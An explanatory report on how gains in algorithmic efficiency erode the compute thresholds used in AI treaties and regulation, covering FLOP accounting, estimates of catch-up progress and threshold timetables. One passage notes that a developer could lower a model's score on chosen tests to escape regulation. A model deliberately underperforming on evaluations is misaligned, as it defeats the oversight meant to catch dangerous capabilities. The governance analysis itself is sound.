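# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the growing enforcement burden of AI compute thresholds

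## What is a compute threshold, and why would a treaty use one?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The rule may forbid the training, place it under official supervision, or require the developer to report the model. The European Union adopted a threshold in its AI Act of 2024. President Biden set one for the United States in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. Several research groups have drafted international treaties that use compute thresholds, hoping to prevent anyone from training a model that could cause a catastrophe.

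Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the computation needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling. For a treaty's threshold to keep blocking the same danger, governments would have to lower it repeatedly, and each reduction would bring more developers, chips and buildings under control.

### Training runs and how engineers measure them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During a training run, computers feed the model data and adjust the parameters step by step to improve its outputs. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

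Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers of the kind that chips use in AI training, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP spent on training it. Chip speed is a different quantity, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. Hence:

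training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through the arithmetic for Nvidia's A100 AI chip. One A100 performs 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer in practice because chips in large clusters rarely run at full speed.

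For large language models, a common rule estimates the same total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, applies the rule to Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Training once on 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 405 billion × 1,000, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The whole first stage of training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

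That first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as the source of a model's intelligence, which later methods mostly harness. In those later methods, known as post-training, developers show the model worked examples, reward it for answers people prefer, and increasingly reward it for solving problems correctly. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during this reward-based stage, called reinforcement learning.

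Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training compute many times over.

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate the compute used in a training run to the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute along with parameters and data, so a company can use small experiments to forecast the loss of a large run. Lower loss has in turn tended to bring better results on practical tests. Developers acted on this pattern, and the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010, according to Heim and Koessler.

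Specific abilities follow the curve less closely. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped at around that level. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that counts a nearly right answer as wrong. Either way, a developer who can forecast a planned model's loss cannot reliably forecast everything the model will be able to do.

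### Why rule-makers count compute

Governments care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that until the model exists. This is the main objection to limiting capability itself in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) commentary on its own draft treaty, which would halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. MIRI thinks that once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to contain. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, which is much harder to do with a limit on FLOP.

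Tests can also understate what a model can do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that software and hacking tasks that take humans longer also required AI agents to generate more text, even when counting only the agent that needed the least. A test with a fixed limit on text therefore cuts the model off on the long tasks that would show its full ability. A developer who wants to escape regulation might also lower a model's score on a chosen test without making the model much weaker.

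Compute avoids several of these problems. Companies plan large runs in detail because the runs are expensive, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins whether it will pass a given threshold. In principle, outsiders can also check how much compute was used. A cloud company that rents out chips has records of how many a customer used and for how long, and an inspector can compare those records with the estimate from the model's design without reading the developer's code or data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

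Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024, and ten times that for 10²⁶, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. A high threshold therefore applies to a few rich companies and exempts universities and start-ups. Whether a given threshold is high enough is disputed. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed American cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

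The last advantage is that large runs need many specialised chips, which are in limited supply. Inspectors can find and count chips, but not ideas or text copied from the internet. Like the previous advantage, this one depends on where the threshold is set. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips working on a 10²⁶ FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

### Where the measure falls short

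Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight, which is why Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The harm a model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

Recent models show how weak the first links have become. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes post-training, and called the news "really bad" for treaties that rely on verifying compute. The revoked American order set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so most of those models would not have exceeded it.

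A second difficulty is counting the compute, because no standard method exists and developers can use compute in places that a simple count leaves out. In distillation, for example, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", but most rules count only the student's run. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind, cites an early case, DistilBERT, in which the student kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. Google DeepMind has a stake in the argument because such rules would bind it, but the accounting gap is real regardless.

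Erben and colleagues propose that, in doubtful cases, an operation should count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They also propose that developers report both the hardware estimate and the design estimate and take the geometric mean. Even so, they expect each definition to give developers an incentive to use methods that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

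Gains after pre-training cause the most trouble for compute thresholds. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, since later stages usually added about 1% to the total. But the Chinese company DeepSeek later used roughly a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Post-training can improve a model greatly. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which Epoch believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI has not published how much compute the extra training took, but Epoch guesses it was less than a tenth of that used for pre-training. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer before it answered.

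A training threshold does not cover that last factor, inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the developer lets it try repeatedly or reason at length. None of the existing threshold regimes that the paper surveys places any duty on inference.

Despite these faults, the critics still see a use for compute. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to appear in the models developers spend the most on, and treats compute as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. How much the faults matter depends on what happens to a developer who crosses the threshold.

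### Reporting, supervision and prohibition

The mildest use of a threshold is to trigger reporting. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A mistaken classification is easy to correct because the developer may show that the model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in this role, as a first filter that leads to better tests. They add that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be.

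Supervision goes further, requiring the developer to declare a training run in advance, obtain approval and let officials watch the run and stop it if necessary. A prohibition bars all training above the threshold. Draft treaties often combine the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds. All four include a ban, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three also require licensing or monitoring in a range below the ban.

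A ban fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's principle. It bases the most final consequence on a crude measure, and no later test can correct a mistake because the model is never built. MIRI accepts this drawback because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

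The two approaches also serve different purposes. A regulatory filter picks out the most advanced models of the day, so it can rise as the leading models grow. Erben and colleagues want the European threshold to work this way, catching the top 10 to 20 models, and they recommended raising it tenfold because it had begun to catch older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. A danger ceiling is meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability, so it has to fall as better training methods make that ability possible with less compute.

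### The argument for an ever lower threshold

The case that a danger ceiling becomes harder and harder to enforce has four steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a training run yields per FLOP, rises as researchers find better methods and better data.
2. A fixed capability therefore needs less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. Even if the requirement only halved each year, which is slower than the roughly threefold annual fall that MIRI cites, 10²⁵ FLOP would shrink to about 10²² in a decade.
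3. The threshold must fall at the same pace, or developers will be able to train a model at the dangerous-capability level, the point at which a model is too dangerous to train, while staying within the law.
4. Each lower threshold brings more actors within its scope, because smaller runs need less money and fewer chips, and they fit in less conspicuous buildings. Governments must then watch more people and places, and they need stronger powers to do it.

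The argument assumes that efficiency gains continue after a treaty takes effect, and that the dangerous level of capability stays where it was when negotiators chose the threshold. The treaty itself might slow efficiency gains, since MIRI's draft combines its FLOP limits with legal restrictions on research into better training methods. Erben and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second assumption, since a model that was once risky may stop being risky as society builds up its defences, some of them with the help of other AI models.

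## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The argument for continually lowering the threshold depends on *g*, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Published estimates of *g* run from about 3 to about 60, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites this whole range. The compute requirement halves about every seven and a half months if *g* is 3, and about every two months if *g* is 60. At the higher rate, a threshold that negotiators review once a year is badly out of date by the first review.

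Some of the spread comes from thin data. More of it arises because researchers measure different things and call them all "algorithmic progress".

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability. If one company reaches a test score with 10²⁵ FLOP and a rival reaches the same score a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress that year was tenfold.

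Frontier progress is the yearly gain that better methods give to the most advanced models at a given compute budget. It is harder to observe because it requires estimating results that nobody has tested, such as how well a 2023 training recipe would have done with a 2025 budget. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a multiplier on the growth in compute. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar and companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, so the largest training runs grow roughly fourfold. Including better methods, the paper conservatively puts the growth in "effective compute" at tenfold a year.

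The two rates can differ widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Among the top scorers, more compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of the data, to GPT-4.5, the best at the end. That increase alone could account for the whole gain in score.

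Methods mattered much more further down the rankings. Among major developers, the compute used by the smallest run that reached a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, from about 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. Even spread over the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, these falls come to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

These data stop in early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Methods may contribute more to capability at the frontier now, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

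Catch-up matters most for a treaty with a danger ceiling. The ceiling has to hold against every developer, including small ones, so it depends on the least compute with which anyone can reach the dangerous level. Frontier progress matters more for a regulatory filter.

### Early estimates, from images to text

To estimate either rate, a researcher needs the training compute, release date, and some measure of ability for many models. Companies often keep the compute secret, and tests stop distinguishing between models within a year or two as scores approach the maximum, so the datasets are small.

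Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early measurement in 2020. They calculated how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best design needed about one forty-fourth as much compute as AlexNet, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later found a faster fall in image classification. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 9 months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or 2.5-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* summarises the two studies as showing a threefold fall a year, which is well above Hernandez and Brown's figure.

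*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast the pre-training compute needed to predict text to a fixed accuracy was falling. It estimated that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. Policy papers that give a threefold figure are usually rounding this estimate. The confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a reduction of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold per year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly gives a range of 2 to 6 times per year.

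*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a different method and estimated a similar rate, with the compute needed for a given capability falling about 3.5-fold a year. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a person. It derived the rate by comparing how time horizons grew with training compute in two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

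Ho's 2024 figure has two shortcomings for a treaty. It covers only pre-training, and its data end in 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on teaching models to reason. In studies from late 2025, researchers tried to fill both gaps.

### Fitting capability against compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first dealt with the problem of tests that wear out. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale, much as chess ratings place players who have never met on one ladder. Their formula is

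score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the original GPT-4 of March 2023 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, at 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute *F*:

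*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a proportional increase in compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can hold capability *C* fixed and cut log *F* by Δ*b*/*k*, so the compute *F* needed falls by a factor of *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k*.

*k* and *b* are hard to separate because compute and methods improved together, so a plot of all models cannot show how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* within model families, where one developer had used the same recipe at several sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average *k* across these 12 models was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, excluding those they believed to be distilled, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since 0.297/0.168 is about 1.77, and *e* to the power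 1.77 is about 5.9, they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

Because *k* sits in the exponent, small differences between the families matter a great deal:

| Model family | *k* | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

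In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute raised capability less than in the other two, so by the formula better methods account for more of the overall gain. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They distrust the result but found no strong reason to drop it. The sixfold figure therefore averages two families that agree and one that does not, with a full range of 1 to 50.

Other choices also change the estimate. Restoring distilled models, which added a Qwen family, gave a rate of about fivefold. Estimating *k* from every model with known compute lowered the rate to between 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold, though this is probably too low because *k* then captures some of the gains due to methods. A plain regression on compute and release date gave twentyfold.

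They also estimated the rate directly from the data, which measures catch-up in the strict sense. For each narrow band of capability, they found the first model and then each later model that had used less compute than any before it in that band. Across the ten bands with enough models to fit a line, the compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold.

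Ho and colleagues consider this method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would mean a drop of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. The gap arose because OpenAI used compute more efficiently than xAI, so it doesn't measure a month of progress.

### Drawing the line of least compute

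Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, used the direct reading as the main method in the institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher argued that a simple method based on more models is better than an elaborate one based on 12. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For each score threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher listed every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, plotted the logarithm of compute against release date, and fitted a straight line.

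The median fall across the twelve thresholds for which a slope could be estimated was 16-fold per year. Scher's weighted mean was 57-fold per year, which Scher rounds to 60. It gives more weight to thresholds with better data and none to the three highest, which few models had yet reached.

A few thresholds account for most of the gap between 16 and 60. Of the nine that were given weight, six gave between 9-fold and 26-fold. The others gave 70-fold, 210-fold and, at a score of 45, about 30,000-fold. Grok 3 reached that score first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch's estimate. Leaving out that threshold while keeping Scher's other slopes and weights lowers the mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

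As a sanity check, Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of six times parameters times tokens, plus 10% for post-training, gives about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second uses only a small part of its network for each token and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, eleven times less. It came out seven and a half months later and did better on the tests. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, an elevenfold saving should take 7.1 months, close to the actual gap.

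This shows that one developer achieved the fast rate once. Scher picked the pair partly because both models were near the efficiency frontier when they were released, so they are weak evidence about the average.

### The objections to Scher's estimate

In the online discussion of the estimate, one critic first objected that two inefficient models had produced the result. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models look like a great advance. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

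The critic did not withdraw a broader objection, that the method is too sensitive to choices that should not matter. In Scher's alternative runs, the estimated fall in compute for individual thresholds ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold a year, and reached far larger values once the data included Grok 4. The results vary this much because the trend line is fitted to the models with the lowest compute estimates, so an estimate that is too low sets the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out. An early draft gave 200-fold because of two wrong entries in the database. Scher replied that the spread is why the interval runs from 2 to 200, and that even the lower results mostly exceed threefold.

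A small recent model may also match an older large one on benchmarks but perform worse in use, because test questions leak into training data over time and developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular tests. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. Ho and colleagues found some evidence that the effect is modest, at least for leading models. Their capability estimates were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that big companies publicise than on benchmarks those companies ignore. The gap is equivalent to two or three months of progress and was not statistically significant. The effect may be larger for small models that compete on public leaderboards.

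The critic also pointed out that reasoning models shift cost from training to inference. The newer Qwen model took one-eleventh of the older one's training compute, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices Scher thought representative, the tests cost about $38 on the newer model, eleven times the $3.40 they cost on the older one. The saving in training was still real, because the two models were also close in ability before any instruction or reasoning training.

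Scher replied that running costs matter little for catastrophic risk because they are small in absolute terms. One study had used language models to write working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic agreed about tasks that today's models already do cheaply, but thought cost would be an obstacle for harder ones. Scher's argument is stronger where a single success would do the damage, because a criminal group can afford thousands of dollars. But inference compute is a real obstacle when the danger comes from running many copies of a model for months, and a training threshold that ignores it will make small developers seem closer to posing that danger than they are.

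By the end, the two disagreed only modestly. The critic thought Scher's figure was too high as a measure of true catch-up, but that threefold was too low.

### Where fast catch-up comes from

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

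Ho's main explanation is better data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, choose the mix with care, and add large amounts of text that other models generate for training. Companies spend billions of dollars on this. Some of the measured gain may also appear only in large training runs, which matters for whether a treaty could slow progress.

Distillation also reduces the compute needed for a given capability, since the student model needs far less than its teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to measure what a model gains from its own training run. Scher thinks this is a mistake when estimating how fast developers can catch up, since they will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. Scher's reasoning seems right for a treaty, with the important exception that distillation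 does not take developers past what their strongest model can do. As Epoch AI notes, it moves an existing capability into a smaller run.

The historical catch-up rate applies in full only if others can copy an existing model at the dangerous-capability level, such as one a company trained before the treaty or one a government keeps in a laboratory. If nobody has trained such a model, the first developer to reach that level has no such model to learn from, and the compute requirement should fall more slowly than Scher's lines suggest. Companies can also make copying harder by restricting access to their models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's staff from Claude.

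Nobody has properly measured how much post-training adds to these gains. Epoch AI's compilation lists estimated gains of 5-fold to 30-fold from individual post-training techniques, and about tenfold from the first reasoning models on hard science and mathematics questions. Few companies publish their post-training compute, so the studies mostly count only pre-training. Scher thinks the omitted compute is under 10% for most of the models in the data. Some models, such as Grok 4, used much more, so the method makes them look more efficient than they were.

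The regression by Mertens and colleagues shows how a threefold and a sixtyfold figure can both be right. It splits each model's efficiency into a part shared by the whole field, a part specific to the developer, and a remainder specific to the model. The shared part plays the same role as Δ*b*/*k* in Ho's formula. In the regression, being a late model rather than an early one added 0.692 to the transformed test score, and a tenfold increase in compute added 0.789. Late models therefore got about 7.5 times as much from each FLOP (10 to the power 0.692/0.789). Measured between the midpoints of the early and late periods, that is a gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the pre-training studies' estimates.

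The other two parts, differences between developers and between models from the same developer, are large. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more from its compute than one at the 10th. The average model improves at roughly the shared rate, but a trend line through the models that used the least compute also reflects the advantages of the best developer and of its luckiest or most specialised model.

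A compute ceiling meant to prevent dangerous capabilities has to hold against the best developer, so Scher's trend line is closer to what a treaty needs. But some of the 41-fold spread must come from luck or from tuning towards one kind of test, and those gains would not carry over to the capabilities a treaty is meant to prevent.

Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the number might change from one day to the next. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated the rate, has argued that one of Ho's earlier papers could overstate growth by as much as ninefold because it assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found differences between developers that show this assumption is wrong.

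### What falling prices add

Public prices provide a separate check. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

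That is the price of using a model, which is only weak evidence of how much compute training takes. Prices can fall because chips improve or competition reduces profit margins. A developer can also train a small model for much longer than usual so that it is cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. The price of a capability may therefore fall while the compute needed to train for it rises.

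Hans Gundlach and co-workers estimate a 3.2-fold annual fall at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, for models that anyone can download and after allowing for better hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay of February 2026, compares this kind of figure with Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three give halving times of six to eight months.

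The agreement between the three figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is for pre-training, one is for inference and one is an executive's guess. Scher still took the price evidence as a small reason to lower the estimate for training.

### The forecasts for September 2026

To quantify their disagreement, Scher and the critic each forecast the least compute that would have trained a model to a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. Their baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold fall, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic forecast about 3 × 10²³, a thirteenfold fall, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴, and warned that the test would tend to overstate real catch-up.

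The date passed, but neither of them appears to have published a verdict, and the index seems to have changed. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, an entry in a model directory that draws on Artificial Analysis data, now lists the same model at 32.9. A model that scores 65 on the current scale is presumably much stronger than the one they had in mind.

The forecast's claim about capability is not in doubt. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* entry ranks the model 100th of the 242 it tracks, down from 10th of 142 at release, so most of the models added since then outrank it. The ranking does not show how much compute those models needed.

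Little else published in the second half of 2026 bears directly on *g*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work, has no estimate of the rate newer than Ho's from February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, still uses the 2024 study's rate for language models.

Recent evidence about the frontier comes from OpenAI, which published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

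Better methods may not be the only cause of the jump. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once, and put its spare computing capacity to use. If so, the jump came partly from a backlog of research and partly from more compute, and neither would keep producing gains at the same pace. The chart plots error against release date, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute and how much from methods. It also covers one company's largest models, not the smallest models that can match an older one.

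To settle the September forecasts, someone would have to rerun a fixed set of tests on the small models of 2026 and estimate the training compute of each one that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This would be slow, since even the token counts in Mertens and colleagues' study had to be collected by hand from developers' pages and release papers.

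## How far would a treaty threshold have to fall, and how soon?

A measured rate of catch-up progress becomes a timetable for a treaty once a model links training methods to the threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model to explain how abilities spread from the richest AI developers to everyone else. It has two equations:

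*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*)

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. Hardware price performance, *f*ₕ, converts that money into a compute budget *b*, measured in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, converts that budget into performance *p*, such as accuracy on a test. Both functions improve over time because chips get cheaper and methods get better.

Better algorithms and chips make a given performance cheaper each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy more performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The compute needed for this task halved about every nine months, and the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, these rates imply a 160-fold fall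 in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

Pilz and colleagues describe a hypothetical "Capability X" that a large investor reaches first, a company with a moderate budget reaches later, and an individual can eventually afford. They assume that everyone has the same methods and spends a constant amount. In practice, leading companies slow the spread by keeping many of their methods secret, and sometimes speed it up by releasing finished models.

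For a danger ceiling, the access effect determines how low the threshold must go, and the performance effect determines how soon companies that obey an unchanged threshold reach the dangerous-capability level.

### The formula and its dates

The model says that *f*ₐ improves but not how fast. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the catch-up factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a budget of *b* performs as well as *gᵗb* would today:

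*p* = *f*ₐ(*gᵗb*)

If a dangerous model takes *T*₀ FLOP to train today, the danger ceiling must therefore be

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ / *gᵗ*

and the time it takes to fall by a factor of *R* is ln *R* / ln *g*.

Nobody knows *T*₀, so the table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. It shows how long the ceiling takes to fall to 10²⁴ and to 10²² at four rates within the published range. The last two columns concern safety margins.

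| Yearly catch-up factor *g* | Years to fall 100-fold, to 10²⁴ | Years to fall 10,000-fold, to 10²² | Years a tenfold margin lasts | Margin needed for yearly reviews that take six months to enter force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 5-fold |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 15-fold |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 90-fold |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 460-fold |

If the treaty took effect in January 2027, its ceiling would have to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP between early 2028 and early 2031. If *T*₀, the compute a dangerous model takes, is really 10²⁷ FLOP, each date comes 2.1 years later at *g* = 3 but only seven months later at *g* = 60.

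Negotiators can allow for such mistakes by setting the threshold below the level they think dangerous. A tenfold margin means starting at 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶, so the threshold reaches 10²⁴ in half the time. In return, governments could leave it unchanged for about two years at the slowest rate of efficiency gains, or seven months at the fastest, without letting a dangerous model through.

If officials review the threshold once a year and each change takes six months to enter force, a threshold can be 18 months out of date before its replacement applies. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold must therefore start below the dangerous level by a factor of *g* to the power 1.5. That factor is about 5 at *g* = 3, which is manageable, but several hundred at *g* = 60.

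MIRI's draft treaty has a margin of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the compute used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly as a buffer against better methods, based on the state of the field in August 2025. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP at that time, the buffer was 100-fold. By December 2026, with no government having signed, it would have shrunk to about 23-fold at *g* = 3 and about 2-fold at *g* = 20, and it would have disappeared at *g* = 60.

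### Supervised data centres and small clusters

Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher, points out in *The Closing Window* that efficiency gains undermine a treaty in two places. In a supervised data centre, a developer can train a dangerous model while staying under the old threshold. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold, which inspectors are already there to enforce. In a cluster too small for the treaty to supervise, the owner can eventually train the same model. Lowering the threshold does not help there because nobody is checking, so governments have to reduce the size of cluster that people may own without supervision.

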